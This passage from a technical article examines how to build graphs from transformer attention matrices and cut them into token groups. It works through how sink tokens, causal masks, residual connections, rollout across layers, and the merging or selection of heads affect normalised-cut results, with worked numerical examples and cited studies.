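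These two constructions may be more similar than they look. Ivanova and colleagues find the second eigenvector by power iteration, which removes the leading eigenvector and then repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. This converges to the remaining eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. On the six-token matrix that eigenvalue is −1, and its eigenvector gives {a1, a2, y} and {b1, b2, x}, the same groups as AAᵀ. The walk's directed Laplacian does not favour those groups, so the term "random walk" is not enough to identify a method. For images the difference may be small, because patches of the same object attend to one another, so the large eigenvalues are likely to be positive. Ivanova and colleagues do not include averaging among their constructions.

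They also judge each segmentation by its overlap with human-labelled regions, and warn that these labels vary in detail. In one baseball photograph, the labels group the players with their gloves and helmets, while a finer cut separates the clothing and limbs. Two methods can get similar scores against such labels and still produce different regions.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) illustrates the risk outside attention. It clusters features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, by comparing graphs of the tokens that occur together when each feature is active. The purity of the clusters (the share of members that belong to their cluster's main category) was 0.757 with undirected graphs and 0.754 with directed ones. But with directed graphs, no cluster had alphabetic features as its main category, so the groups changed even though the score barely did. The analogy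 to attention is loose, because the directions were guesses based on how common each token was, and the experiment compared whole graphs instead of cutting one.

A direct test on attention would compare the partitions with one another as well as with labels. For a single head, a user can score each method's partition on the other methods' graphs, as in the six-token table. If averaging's partition also has a nearly minimal Ncut on the shared-target graph, the choice between those two methods matters little for that head. If its Ncut there is close to 1 while another split's is near zero, the two graphs contain different groups, and the user has to decide which kind suits the analysis.

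## What sink tokens and causal masks do to each cut

Sink tokens and causal masks, two common features of attention matrices, make a cut's value less informative about the text. A sink token raises the cut ratio of any group that excludes it, by an amount that depends on the graph. A causal mask makes the split between early and late tokens look good even when attention doesn't depend on content.

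### Ten groups and one sink

Suppose there are 100 ordinary tokens in ten groups of ten, plus one sink. Each ordinary token gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over its own group, including itself, so each member gets 0.04. The sink gives 0.01 to each ordinary token and nothing to itself. A useful graph should give a true group a much lower cut ratio than a mixed set made of one token from each group. If there were no sink and all attention stayed within the groups, every method in the table would give a ratio of 0 for the true group and 0.90 for the mixed set.

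| Method | True group | One token from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Larger of the two weights | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Smaller of the two weights | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Shared targets, AAᵀ | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| Shared targets, discounted with β = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Shared targets, discounted with β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Shared sources, AᵀA | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Random walk | 0.60 | 0.96 |

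Under averaging, the ten members of a true group give 6 units of attention to the sink and receive 0.1 from it. In total they give 10 units and receive 4.1, so the ratio is 6.1/14.1 = 0.43. In the mixed set, only the 0.04 that each token gives itself stays inside. The set gives 9.6 units to tokens outside it and receives 3.7 from them, so the ratio is 13.3/14.1 = 0.94.

AAᵀ makes links within groups only slightly stronger than links between them. Any two ordinary tokens share the sink as a target, which adds 0.6² = 0.36 to their link. Two members of the same group also share ten ordinary targets, but these add only 10 × 0.04² = 0.016. Each token therefore has 90 links of 0.36 to other groups and ten of 0.376 within its own, including one to itself. The best two-way cut isolates the sink, whose row is unlike any other, instead of separating the groups. Its Ncut is 0.976, compared with about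 0.996 for every split between groups.

Discounting restores most of the contrast, but only at full strength. With the exponent of 0.5 that Satuluri and Parthasarathy preferred, a true group still has a ratio of 0.85.

The random walk spends 37.5% of its time on the sink. A step from an ordinary token leaves the true group with probability 0.6 and the mixed set with probability 0.96. Meilă and Pentney's weighted cut, with group size as volume, gives the same two ratios.

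The smaller-weight rule looks best because the sink barely attends to any one token, but under a causal mask it leaves no edges between tokens. If the sink comes first in a masked text, the ratios for averaging stay at 0.43 and 0.94, those for AAᵀ become 0.898 and 0.902, and those for full discounting become 0.54 and 0.90. The walk has no usable ratios because π puts all its weight on the sink.

A sink also gives lopsided splits a lower Ncut than balanced ones. In a two-way split under averaging, the side without the sink has a ratio of 0.43 however many whole groups it contains, while the side with the sink has a lower ratio when it keeps more of the tokens. Splitting off one group therefore has an Ncut of 0.47, and separating five groups from the other five has an Ncut of 0.66, although both splits follow the true boundaries equally well.

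### A floor on the cut ratio

Under averaging, a sink sets a minimum that no grouping can beat. Suppose a group U excludes the sink and its members give the sink an average share p of their attention. Then out(U) is at least p|U|. The group receives in(U) from outside and |U| − out(U) from its own members, so its cut ratio is

(out(U) + in(U)) / (2|U| − out(U) + in(U))

This fraction rises with both out(U) and in(U). It is lowest when the group gives nothing to outsiders except the sink and receives nothing from them, which gives

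cut ratio ≥ p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.6, the floor is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, so the true groups in the example are almost as good as any group of ordinary tokens can be, even though a ratio of 0.43 would normally suggest a weak component.

For the weighted cut with group size as volume, the floor is p. For fully discounted shared targets, the earlier formula for the cut implies that the sink alone adds p(1 − f) to the ratio of U, where f is the fraction of the sink's incoming attention that comes from U. In the example, f is about 0.1, which gives a floor of about 0.54. In a long text with many groups, f is close to zero, so the floor is close to p.

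These floors make it risky to apply a single Ncut threshold to different heads, layers or models. A head with a strong sink can have a higher Ncut than a head with a weak one and still separate the remaining tokens more cleanly.

### Measured sink shares

In real models, sinks often receive about as much attention as in the example. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that about 60% of all attention went to sinks across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, measured on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. Oskin defines sinks broadly, as the opening marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention. Some of these tokens carry content, so the share going to a single sink is lower.

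*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports a narrower measurement by Qiu and colleagues (2025), who counted only attention to the first token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, that token received 46.7% of attention on average. The share fell to 4.8% when Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate that lets an idle head output nothing.

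The table lists the lower bounds that these shares imply under averaging, assuming that all the sinks are outside the group and that the group's members give them the average share of their attention.

| Model | What counts as a sink | Sink share | Floor on the cut ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all layers | broad definition | 60% | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 2 | broad definition | 84% | 0.72 |
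| Mistral-7B, layers 0 and 13 | broad definition | 35–39% | 0.21–0.24 |
| 15-billion-parameter model, all layers | first token | 46.7% | 0.30 |
| Same model, most affected layer | first token | 83% | 0.71 |
| Same model with gating | first token | 4.8% | 0.02 |

Gating would nearly eliminate attention sinks, but the effect may depend on scale, since Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce it in models with about one million parameters. Sinks are widespread in ungated models. Su and colleagues report that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other language models.

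Sinks can be even stronger in cross-attention, which links a translation to its source sentence. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) measured cross-attention in the translation model NLLB-200 on 1,000 sentences in each of four African languages. The end-of-sentence marker received 78–87% of it, and content tokens received 9–17%. Cross-attention matrices are rectangular, so they can't be averaged with their transposes, but they can be turned into sender–receiver graphs. The floor for a co-cluster without the sink is again p/(2 − p), here between 0.64 and 0.77.

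All these figures come from language models. The formula is the same for image models, but the shares may be quite different.

### Deleting, discounting or rescaling

The most direct remedy is to delete the sink's row and column and divide each remaining row by its new total. In the example, every token then gives 0.1 to each member of its group, and the cut ratios return to 0 and 0.90.

Removing the sink and renormalising each row discards how much attention each token gave to the sink. If a token gives 0.98 to the sink and 0.02 to a comma, renormalising turns the second weight into 1, so an idle head appears to have a strong link. Oskin found that in a quarter of Mistral-7B's heads, more than 22.6% of tokens gave at least 90% of their attention to sinks. Renormalising would multiply the remaining weights in those rows by ten or more.

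Another of Oskin's tests suggests that attention to a sink should not count as weak attention to other tokens. At the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over its last 64 tokens damaged the model's predictions more than switching the head off. Deleting the sink without renormalising avoids this problem when averaging, because idle tokens then have low degrees and contribute little to any volume. This doesn't work for a random walk, whose rows must sum to 1.

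Deletion also requires deciding which tokens are sinks. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the internal vectors of the opening marker and the first line break are both more than 600 times as long as the median token's, while those of later line breaks are of ordinary length. Removing only the first token could therefore leave a second sink in place. A rule based only on attention received would remove too much, because a main character's name may receive a lot of attention because it matters to the text. Su and colleagues therefore count a token as a sink only if it receives a lot of attention and carries little meaning. In an image, even a correctly identified sink may be a patch of background that belongs in a segment, so deleting it leaves a hole in that segment.

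Discounting avoids this decision, but it weakens evidence from both a sink and a name that many tokens attend to. The sink's share also still limits how low the ratio can go.

Sinkhorn scaling goes further by dividing each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeating until all rows and columns sum to 1. In the example, after scaling, each ordinary token gives 0.01 to the sink and 0.099 to each member of its group. A true group's ratio falls to 0.01, while the mixed set's is 0.90. *Sinkformers*, a 2022 design discussed in *Self-Attention as Transport*, builds this scaling into the transformer, whereas the example applies it to the matrix afterwards.

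For unmasked attention with scores of the form k_ij + a_i + b_j, the scaling cancels both the row biases a_i and the column biases b_j. When k is symmetric, the scaled matrix is symmetric too, so it already defines an undirected graph. The drawback is that the scaling removes all differences in how much attention tokens receive, whether they come from biases or from real mutual links. It also magnifies the columns of tokens that receive almost no attention, where small errors may matter most.

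Sinkhorn scaling fails under a causal mask because it drives every link between different tokens towards zero. The first row is (1, 0, …, 0), so the first column already sums to 1 and its other entries must be zero. The second row must then have its only nonzero entry on the diagonal, and the same argument applies to each later row. The identity is therefore the only causal matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Averaging the two directions first and then scaling S avoids this problem. In the masked version of the sink example, it again gives a true group a ratio of 0.01.

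### A cut from position alone

Removing a sink does not remove the effect of the causal mask. Uniform causal attention isolates that effect because its weights do not depend on content. Token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token.

Split n tokens after the first xn, where x is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each late token i gives a total of xn/i to the early part. Adding this up over all the late tokens gives

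Σ_{i > xn} xn/i ≈ xn·ln(1/x)

The early part gives nothing back. Averaging halves the attention that crosses the boundary, so, as shares of n,

cut = ½x·ln(1/x)

early volume = x + ½x·ln(1/x)

The early tokens give x of the attention and receive x + x·ln(1/x), and the early volume is the average of these two amounts. The total volume is 1, so the late part has the remainder. At x = 0.3, the cut is 0.181 and the volumes are 0.481 and 0.519, so the Ncut is 0.376 + 0.348 = 0.72.

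A random split has an Ncut of about 1, because attention crosses the boundary in proportion to the volumes. The early/late split has a lower Ncut, which stays between 0.68 and 0.72 from x = 0.02 to x = 0.3, with a minimum near x = 0.09, and is still only 0.79 at the midpoint. A method could report such a split as two components of a text when the split reflects only the causal mask.

The other graphs have the same problem. The table uses the limit of a long text.

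| Method | Split after 10% | Split after 30% | Split after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Shared targets, AAᵀ | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Shared targets, discounted with β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shared sources, AᵀA | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Weighted cut of A, group size as volume | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The first two rows agree because their graphs are nearly identical up to a constant factor, which does not affect the Ncut. If token i comes before token j, they share i targets, each contributing 1/i × 1/j, so their link in AAᵀ is 1/j. Their link in S is half that. Only the self-links have a different ratio, and they become negligible in a long text.

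The weighted cut has a more serious bias. It counts only outgoing attention, and the first token sends none to other tokens. With uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, isolating the first token gives a weighted cut of about 0.006, so a meaningless split looks almost perfect.

A strong sink can hide the positional cut. Suppose every token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the tokens the mask allows. Under averaging, the early/late split at x = 0.3 has an Ncut of 1.16, hardly better than the 1.18 for a random split of the same sizes. Deleting the sink and renormalising the rows restores uniform causal attention, and the Ncut returns to 0.72. Removing a sink from masked attention can therefore expose a positional cut, so it is worth checking for one afterwards.

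### The conductance landscape

*Self-Attention as Transport*, by Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, derives the same landscape on a sender–receiver graph. It places both copies of each early token on one side of the cut, so the weight across the boundary is out + in, and the volume is attention given plus attention received. Both are twice their values in S, so the cut ratios are the same as under averaging.

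For a split after t tokens, the paper defines u = H_n − H_t, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Here u is the exact value that ln(1/x) approximates. The early part's cut ratio, u/(2 + u), is a lower bound on the conductance, which is the cut divided by the smaller of the two volumes.

The paper proves that the conductance of every early/late split is at least 1/5, whatever the length of the text. When the early part has the smaller volume, it contains at most half the tokens. Then u is the sum of at least n/2 terms, each at least 1/n, so u is at least 1/2 and u/(2 + u) is at least 0.5/2.5 = 1/5. A separate argument covers the case where the late part has the smaller volume.

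For long texts the lowest conductance is higher, at 0.364, and occurs at about x = 0.32. The two volumes are equal there, so the Ncut is twice the conductance, or 0.73. The Ncut reaches its minimum much earlier because it adds both ratios, while conductance depends only on the larger ratio.

The floor applies to uniform attention, and many real heads fall below it. The paper computed every early/late split for three models on up to 50 texts from each dataset. The ranges below show the variation across datasets, and each percentage is calculated over every head on every text.

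| Model | Cases below 1/5 | Mean of lowest conductance | Mean position of that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18–19% | 0.43–0.45 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Pythia-160M | 45–63% | 0.17–0.29 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Flan-T5, decoder part | 80–82% | 0.09–0.11 | 0.44–0.47 |

GPT-2's mean is higher than the 0.364 for uniform attention. Sinks could explain this, since a sink share of 0.6 alone would keep the conductance of every split above 0.42. The lower values for the other two models could come from heavier attention to recent tokens.

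Attention to recent tokens can make the cut very small, even when the head ignores content. If each token attends evenly to itself and the previous w − 1 tokens, only the first w − 1 tokens after a boundary attend across it. The paper shows that the conductance is then at most w/min(t, n − t). For a window of 50 and a split halfway through 2,000 tokens, this bound is 0.05. The actual conductance is about 0.012, which gives an Ncut of about 0.025.

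Real heads mix such local attention with other patterns. Oskin found that in Mistral-7B, about half of the non-sink attention goes to the current token or the 64 before it.

### A baseline without content

Uniform causal attention is a useful baseline for judging a reported component. If a two-way split under averaging has an Ncut of 0.7 and one side contains mostly early tokens, position alone could explain the result. The same Ncut for two groups scattered through the text would be more interesting, because the mask does not favour such a split.

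For heads that prefer recent tokens, the uniform baseline is too easy to beat. A stricter baseline would average a head's attention from each position i to each position j over many unrelated texts of the same length. This preserves the mask, the sink at the start and the preference for recent tokens, but averages out much of the effect of content. The user would then score the reported partition on both the real matrix and the baseline, after the same symmetrisation. Similar scores would mean that the partition reflects position. A much lower Ncut on the real matrix would be evidence that the partition reflects content. A slightly lower Ncut would not, because the search optimised the partition for that matrix.

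This test should not rule out every contiguous group, since paragraphs and clauses are contiguous and a change of topic may fall where the cut does. It should check whether the real matrix has an unusually low cut at that boundary compared with the baseline's cut there.

### Rescaling causal rows

*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* corrects for the mask before cutting. It first discards the tokens of the system prompt and instructions, which also removes any sink at the start of the prompt. It then averages the attention between the tokens of each pair of data points, so that each row and column represents one data point. The next three steps are:

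1. Divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1.
2. Rescale each row by its number of non-zero entries.
3. Symmetrise the matrix and use it as the edge weights for spectral clustering.

The second step addresses an imbalance between rows. The second data point can attend only to itself and the first, so it gives the first a large weight even if the two are very different, while later points divide their attention among many more. Rescaling presumably means multiplying, since dividing would make the imbalance worse, but the paper does not say so explicitly.

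Multiplying row i by i exactly removes the positional cut from uniform causal attention. Every permitted weight goes from 1/i to 1, so after symmetrising, all links between different points are equal and every split has an Ncut of about 1. For other matrices, the scaled weight i × A_ij is the observed weight divided by its value under uniform attention.

Dividing by the stricter baseline in the same way could also correct for recency and sinks. But where the baseline weight is close to zero, a tiny observed weight could produce a strong link.

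Rescaling by row length does not correct for sink tokens or causal masks. If a sink remains in the matrix and receives 0.6 from every token, its link from token i becomes 0.6i before symmetrising, so the sink's links grow along the text. Other concentrated rows grow in the same way, so a token that gives all its attention to one earlier token gets a link of 10 if it is tenth and 1,000 if it is thousandth. This difference is modest in the paper's lists of 10 to 50 data points, but in a long text a few late tokens with concentrated attention could determine the cut.

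## Choosing and combining layers and heads

Every cut so far has used a single attention matrix. A model such as Mistral-7B produces 1,024 of them for each text, so a user who wants one set of groups must select some or combine them. Merging heads before symmetrising can give different groups from symmetrising each head first.

### Merging heads before or after symmetrising

Write A_h for the matrix of head h, H for the number of heads and Ā for their mean. As noted earlier, averaging the two directions gives the same graph S in either order. The shared-target similarity lacks this property because it multiplies matrices. Merging the heads first gives

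ĀĀᵀ = (1/H²) Σ_g Σ_h A_g A_hᵀ

The terms with g ≠ h are cross-terms. They link token i to token j when i attends to some target in one head and j attends to the same target in a different head. Computing A_h A_hᵀ for each head and then averaging leaves these terms out. For two heads, the gap between the two orders is

½(A₁A₁ᵀ + A₂A₂ᵀ) − ĀĀᵀ = ¼(A₁ − A₂)(A₁ − A₂)ᵀ

which is zero only if the heads are identical.

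Suppose head 1 has the rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and head 2 has the rows (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In head 1, tokens 1 and 3 both attend mostly to token 2. Tokens 1 and 2 attend mostly to different tokens within each head, but each attends mostly to token 2 in one head and to token 3 in the other, so both have the row (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) in the average Ā. The table gives the Ncut for separating each token from the other two.

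| Method | Token 1 alone | Token 2 alone | Token 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, either order | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| Shared targets, heads merged first | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Shared targets, products merged last | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Random walk, heads merged first | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Random walk, flows merged last | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

Merging the heads first groups token 1 with token 2, while merging the products last groups token 1 with token 3. Merging last is better when heads serve different functions, since attending to a name in one head may be unrelated to attending to it in another.

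For the random walk, the stationary distribution of the mean matrix differs from the mean of the heads' stationary distributions. Here π is (0.10, 0.47, 0.43) for head 1 and uniform for head 2, with a mean of (0.22, 0.40, 0.38), but π for Ā is (0.22, 0.45, 0.33). A walker on Ā picks a head at random at every step, whereas the mean of the distributions describes walkers who each stay with one head. The gap can grow when the walk on one head moves slowly. Replacing A₁ with 0.9I + 0.1A₁ leaves π for head 1 unchanged but reduces that head's weight in the merged walk from 1/2 to 1/11.

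A user can also average the heads' flows, as in the last row of the table. Inflow still equals outflow at every token, so the directed cut remains valid. Under a causal mask, averaging the heads before or after computing π gives the same π, because every head's π puts all its weight on the first token.

### Heads that cancel each other

Merging heads first can also erase groups that are visible in each head. Suppose a sentence has two verbs and two nouns. In one head, each word splits its attention evenly over its own class, and in a second head, evenly over the other class. Every entry of Ā is then 0.25, and no method can find groups in it. The product A_h A_hᵀ is the same for both heads, with links of 0.5 within each class and none between classes, so merging the heads after computing these products gives the word classes an Ncut of 0.

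Lei and Lin (2020), in *Bias-adjusted spectral clustering in multi-layer stochastic block models*, studied this problem for several undirected networks on the same points, where each network corresponds to a head here. They simulated 200 points in two equal communities and 30 networks, each with one of two link patterns chosen at random. The patterns have the same eigenvectors, but the second eigenvalue is 0.375 in one and −0.25 in the other, so it averages about 0.06. Clustering the plain sum of the networks therefore worked badly, as intended. Squaring makes both values positive, so they no longer cancel.

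The sum of the squared matrices also worked badly until Lei and Lin set its diagonal to zero. In a network of 0s and 1s, each diagonal entry of the square is a point's number of links, which reveals little about its community and can obscure the community signal when links are rare. For attention, the diagonal of A_h A_hᵀ measures how concentrated each token's attention is, so there is a similar case for setting it to zero.

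*General Community Detection with Optimal Recovery Conditions for Multi-relational Sparse Networks* (2020) also clusters the sum of squares, because squaring produces groups with strong internal links whether the original links lie within communities or between them. These results assume that all the networks share one set of communities. Heads may not, in which case neither order will recover a grouping that suits them all.

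### Adding the residual connection

A transformer layer adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector. This is the residual connection, and the attention matrix A leaves it out. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) accounts for it by adding the identity matrix and rescaling the rows, which gives

Â = ½(I + A)

Like any uniform self-loop, this leaves the directed Laplacian's eigenvectors and groups unchanged.

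Under averaging, the identity halves the cut and changes the degree of token i from (1 + c_i)/2 to (3 + c_i)/4. In terms of the original graph S, the cut ratio becomes

cut(U) / (vol(U) + |U|)

With the identity added, the volume partly reflects group size, which reduces the influence of popular tokens and can change which split is best. Adding the identity also lowers every ratio. In the example with ten groups and a sink, the ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.18 for a true group and from 0.94 to 0.39 for a mixed set. Ncut values computed with the identity are therefore not comparable to values computed without it.

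The shared-target similarity changes most:

ÂÂᵀ = ¼(I + A + Aᵀ + AAᵀ)

This is the earlier self-loop formula divided by four, so it again mixes direct attention with shared targets. With several heads, the order of merging affects only the AAᵀ term. The equal weights on I and A are a convention, but their actual balance depends on the lengths of the vectors the layer adds together, which the attention matrix does not contain.

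### Multiplying across layers

Attention rollout, also from Abnar and Zuidema, combines layers by multiplying their matrices:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of R is found by multiplying the weights along each path through the layers between two tokens, then adding up the results for all such paths. Multiplication has to come before symmetrisation, because the product of two symmetric matrices is generally not symmetric.

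Rollout is meant to trace where information comes from. It is a poor basis for a cut because multiplying by another layer's attention matrix replaces each row with a weighted average of the existing rows, so the rows tend to become more alike. The Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows, measures how different they still are. It is 1 if two tokens share no targets and 0 if all the rows are identical.

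Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, apply a classical result to show that every row of R is within a total difference of 2κ from the average row, v. When κ is small, R is therefore close to a matrix in which every row is v. Such a matrix has no groups. All its shared-target links are equal, so every split has an Ncut of 1, and the same holds for the random walk. Under averaging, if a group contains a share x of the tokens and a share q of the total of v, writing out the cut and volumes gives

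Ncut = 1 + (x − q)² / ((x + q)(2 − x − q))

This is never below 1, and it depends only on how much attention each token receives.

For example, suppose a text has two equal groups, and in every layer each token spreads 90% of its attention evenly over its own group and 10% over the other. After L layers of rollout, the Ncut of the true split is 1 − 0.9^L, which is 0.10 for one layer, 0.72 for 12 and 0.97 for 32. The true split is still the best one in this idealised case, but in a real model small irregularities could easily hide a difference of 0.03.

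The rows don't have to converge. If two groups never attend to each other, κ stays at 1 and multiplication preserves the groups at any depth. Biccari and colleagues point out that the bound on a product of layers does not by itself guarantee that κ shrinks. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic data, they found that the rows became more alike with depth. This supports the concern, although each token represented a variable rather than a word.

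A causal mask and a sink make the problem worse, because attention that reaches the first token never leaves. If every later token places at least 60% of its attention on the first token in each layer, each multiplication reduces a row's total weight on later tokens to at most 70% of its previous value. After 12 layers, at least 98% of every row's weight is on the first token.

The stable rank of R is a quick check. It is the sum of R's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It equals 1 when all the rows are identical, and is about 1.08 after 12 layers in the two-group example. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) uses this measure on the rollout of a two-layer causal model. That paper multiplies I + A without halving, which changes neither the stable rank nor the normalised cut.

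### Which layers contain groups

*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on single layers. Wang, Ren and Wilson clustered numerical data points using attention from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took one layer at a time and averaged the attention over all its heads before applying the rescaling described earlier.

In the plotted examples, most middle layers show clear blocks that match the true clusters, and most heads show similar blocks. The final layer instead has vertical and slanted stripes. Attention from the model's written labels to the data showed no clusters until the model was fine-tuned, so the grouping was present in the attention between data points before the model could use it well in its answers.

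The paper's headline accuracies, given earlier, are 85% for the best layer and 74% for written answers. The detailed results cover problems with two clusters and also give the accuracy for one fixed layer, layer 23 counting from zero. The table averages these accuracies over seven distributions, some with many outliers.

| Data | Best layer | Layer 23 | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per point | 73% | 73% | 72% |
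| Two coordinates | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| Three coordinates | 81% | 75% | 67% |
| All three | 78% | 75% | 70% |
| All three, after fine-tuning | 85% | 82% | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, the fixed layer still beats the written answers, but by 5 points instead of the headline 11. No single condition in the detailed results has both headline scores, 85% and 74%, which may come from a different set of problems. With two clusters and labels matched to maximise accuracy, accuracy cannot fall below 50%, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

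The best-layer figures are also biased upwards, because Wang and colleagues found the best layer by comparing each layer's clusters with the true labels. The model has 32 layers, and the standard error of each score is 1 to 2 points. If all the layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the average by about two standard errors, or 2 to 4 points. Selection alone could therefore explain the 3-point gap between the best layer and layer 23. Layer 23's score may also be biased, since Wang and colleagues give no reason for choosing that layer.

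Choosing a layer on the same data used to measure accuracy can overstate the result. Noël's *Geometry of Reason* reports 94.1% accuracy at telling valid from invalid proofs when the layer and threshold were chosen using all the data. For the same model, accuracy was 85.9% under nested cross-validation, which makes these choices on separate data, and 82.4% on a held-out test set. A user with some labelled texts should choose the layer on one part of them and report the accuracy on the rest. Without labels, it is safer to fix a band of middle layers in advance and check whether neighbouring layers give similar groups.

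### Weighting heads

A common alternative to a plain mean weights each head in proportion to its attention mass, the sum of all the entries in its matrix. If the matrices are row-stochastic, the result is the same as the plain mean, because each of the n rows sums to 1, so all H heads have a mass of n and a weight of 1/H.

In *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, Noël reports that equal weights and mass weights give effects in the same direction that peak at the same layers. The two graphs are identical, so this agreement is not evidence of robustness. *Geometry of Reason* notes that the masses are equal, yet it lists an accuracy of 93.6% for equal weights and 94.1% for mass weights, a difference of about two proofs out of 454. The weighting cannot cause this difference, so something else must have differed between the runs, such as numerical precision.

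The same comparison gives 91.4% for a single "max-head". The paper doesn't define this term, and if it meant the head with the greatest mass, all the heads would tie. If the figure is for a single head, merging heads seems to have helped a little in that task.

As an alternative, Noël learned non-negative weights that sum to 1 for each layer by minimising the squared error across conditions on held-out data. The results varied more smoothly from layer to layer, but the conclusions about the early layers did not change. The paper gives no figures for this test, which concerned Fiedler values and so doesn't show whether learned weights would change a partition. Weighting heads by their second eigenvalue made almost no difference to Erel and colleagues' image segmentation.

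Head masses do differ after a user deletes a sink without rescaling the rows. A head that sent most of its attention to the sink then has a low mass and small entries, so a plain mean already gives it less influence. Weighting by mass would reduce that influence a second time.

### Selecting heads

Whether to merge heads depends on how similar they are. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the output vectors that heads produce for the tokens of 1,000 texts. Within a layer, different heads tended to focus on different tokens of the same text. This suggests that heads will group the tokens of ordinary prose differently, even though most heads produced the same groupings for Wang and colleagues' lists of numbers. The comparison used output vectors instead of attention weights, so it does not directly show how the attention graphs differ.

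Heads can be selected by their function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) classifies a head if it attends to a particular kind of target at least 30 times as strongly as to other tokens. The targets include the first token, the previous token, the token itself and earlier copies of the same word. A user could apply this rule to drop heads that attend mainly to the first token, which are often idle, and heads that attend to the previous token, which would mostly group neighbouring words together. The threshold of 30 is arbitrary, and many useful heads may fit none of the categories.

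Another option is to cluster the heads before clustering the tokens. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes each head of an image model by how a summary token attends to the image patches, correlates these descriptions and applies a normalised cut to the heads. Similar heads sometimes occur in different layers. Merging only the heads within each cluster would give one token graph per cluster, each with its own partition. However, two heads can have similar attention from the summary token but different attention between patches, so comparing whole attention matrices would be better for this purpose.

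Choosing the number of head clusters raises the same selection problem as choosing the layer. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* also clusters heads, and tries five cluster counts between 4 and 12. It keeps the count whose clusters agree best with its classification of the heads, so this agreement is not independent evidence for the clusters.

### Consensus and joint clustering

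To form a consensus, a user cuts each head separately and records the share of heads that place each pair of tokens in the same group:

C_ij = (number of heads with i and j together) / H

C is symmetric, so a normalised cut can divide it into the final groups. Heads with opposite patterns no longer cancel, as long as their separate cuts give the same groups. In the verb–noun example, using shared targets recovers the word classes in both heads, but averaging recovers them only in the head where words attend within their own class.

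The drawback is that every head has equal influence, however weak its groups are. A head that contributes little to the model still produces a partition, and heads that attend mostly to recent tokens can outweigh the rest with splits based on position. Leaving out heads whose Ncut is no better than that of a content-free baseline would reduce this problem. Unrelated splits into two equal halves put a given pair of tokens together about half the time by chance, so a value of 0.5 in C is not evidence that the two tokens are linked.

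Joint clustering instead looks for one partition that fits all the heads, and the result depends on how it measures fit. For a single pattern x, the average score that Zhang and colleagues maximise equals xᵀĀx, the same as if the heads were merged first, so opposite patterns can still cancel.

Lei and Lin began with a least-squares fit, which predicts the links in each network from the groups alone and allows each network its own link strengths within and between groups. One network can then have strong links inside the groups while another has strong links between them. The relaxed solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of Σ A_h², which is why they merge the squares last. Their matrices are symmetric, so A_h² equals both A_h A_hᵀ and A_hᵀA_h. With attention, the user must choose between these two products or square the averaged graph:

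S_h² = ¼(A_h A_hᵀ + A_hᵀA_h + A_h² + (A_hᵀ)²)

The last two terms add two-step paths to the shared targets and shared sources.

*Spectral clustering via adaptive layer aggregation for multi-layer networks* (2020) takes a weighted average of the networks and then clusters the result. Unequal weights can prevent exact cancellation. Averaging the two verb–noun heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the split by word class an Ncut of 0.6, compared with 1 for equal weights. Reversing the weights raises it to 1.4, so whether the groups appear depends on the weights.

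None of this work compares merging, consensus and joint clustering on the same attention matrices. Before choosing a method, a user can cut a sample of heads separately and compare the partitions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. If most pairs of heads score well above the level for content-free baselines, a plain mean of the heads should lose little. If the heads form a few groups whose members agree with each other, each group can have its own partition. If hardly any heads agree, any single partition of the layer will mostly reflect the method used to combine them.
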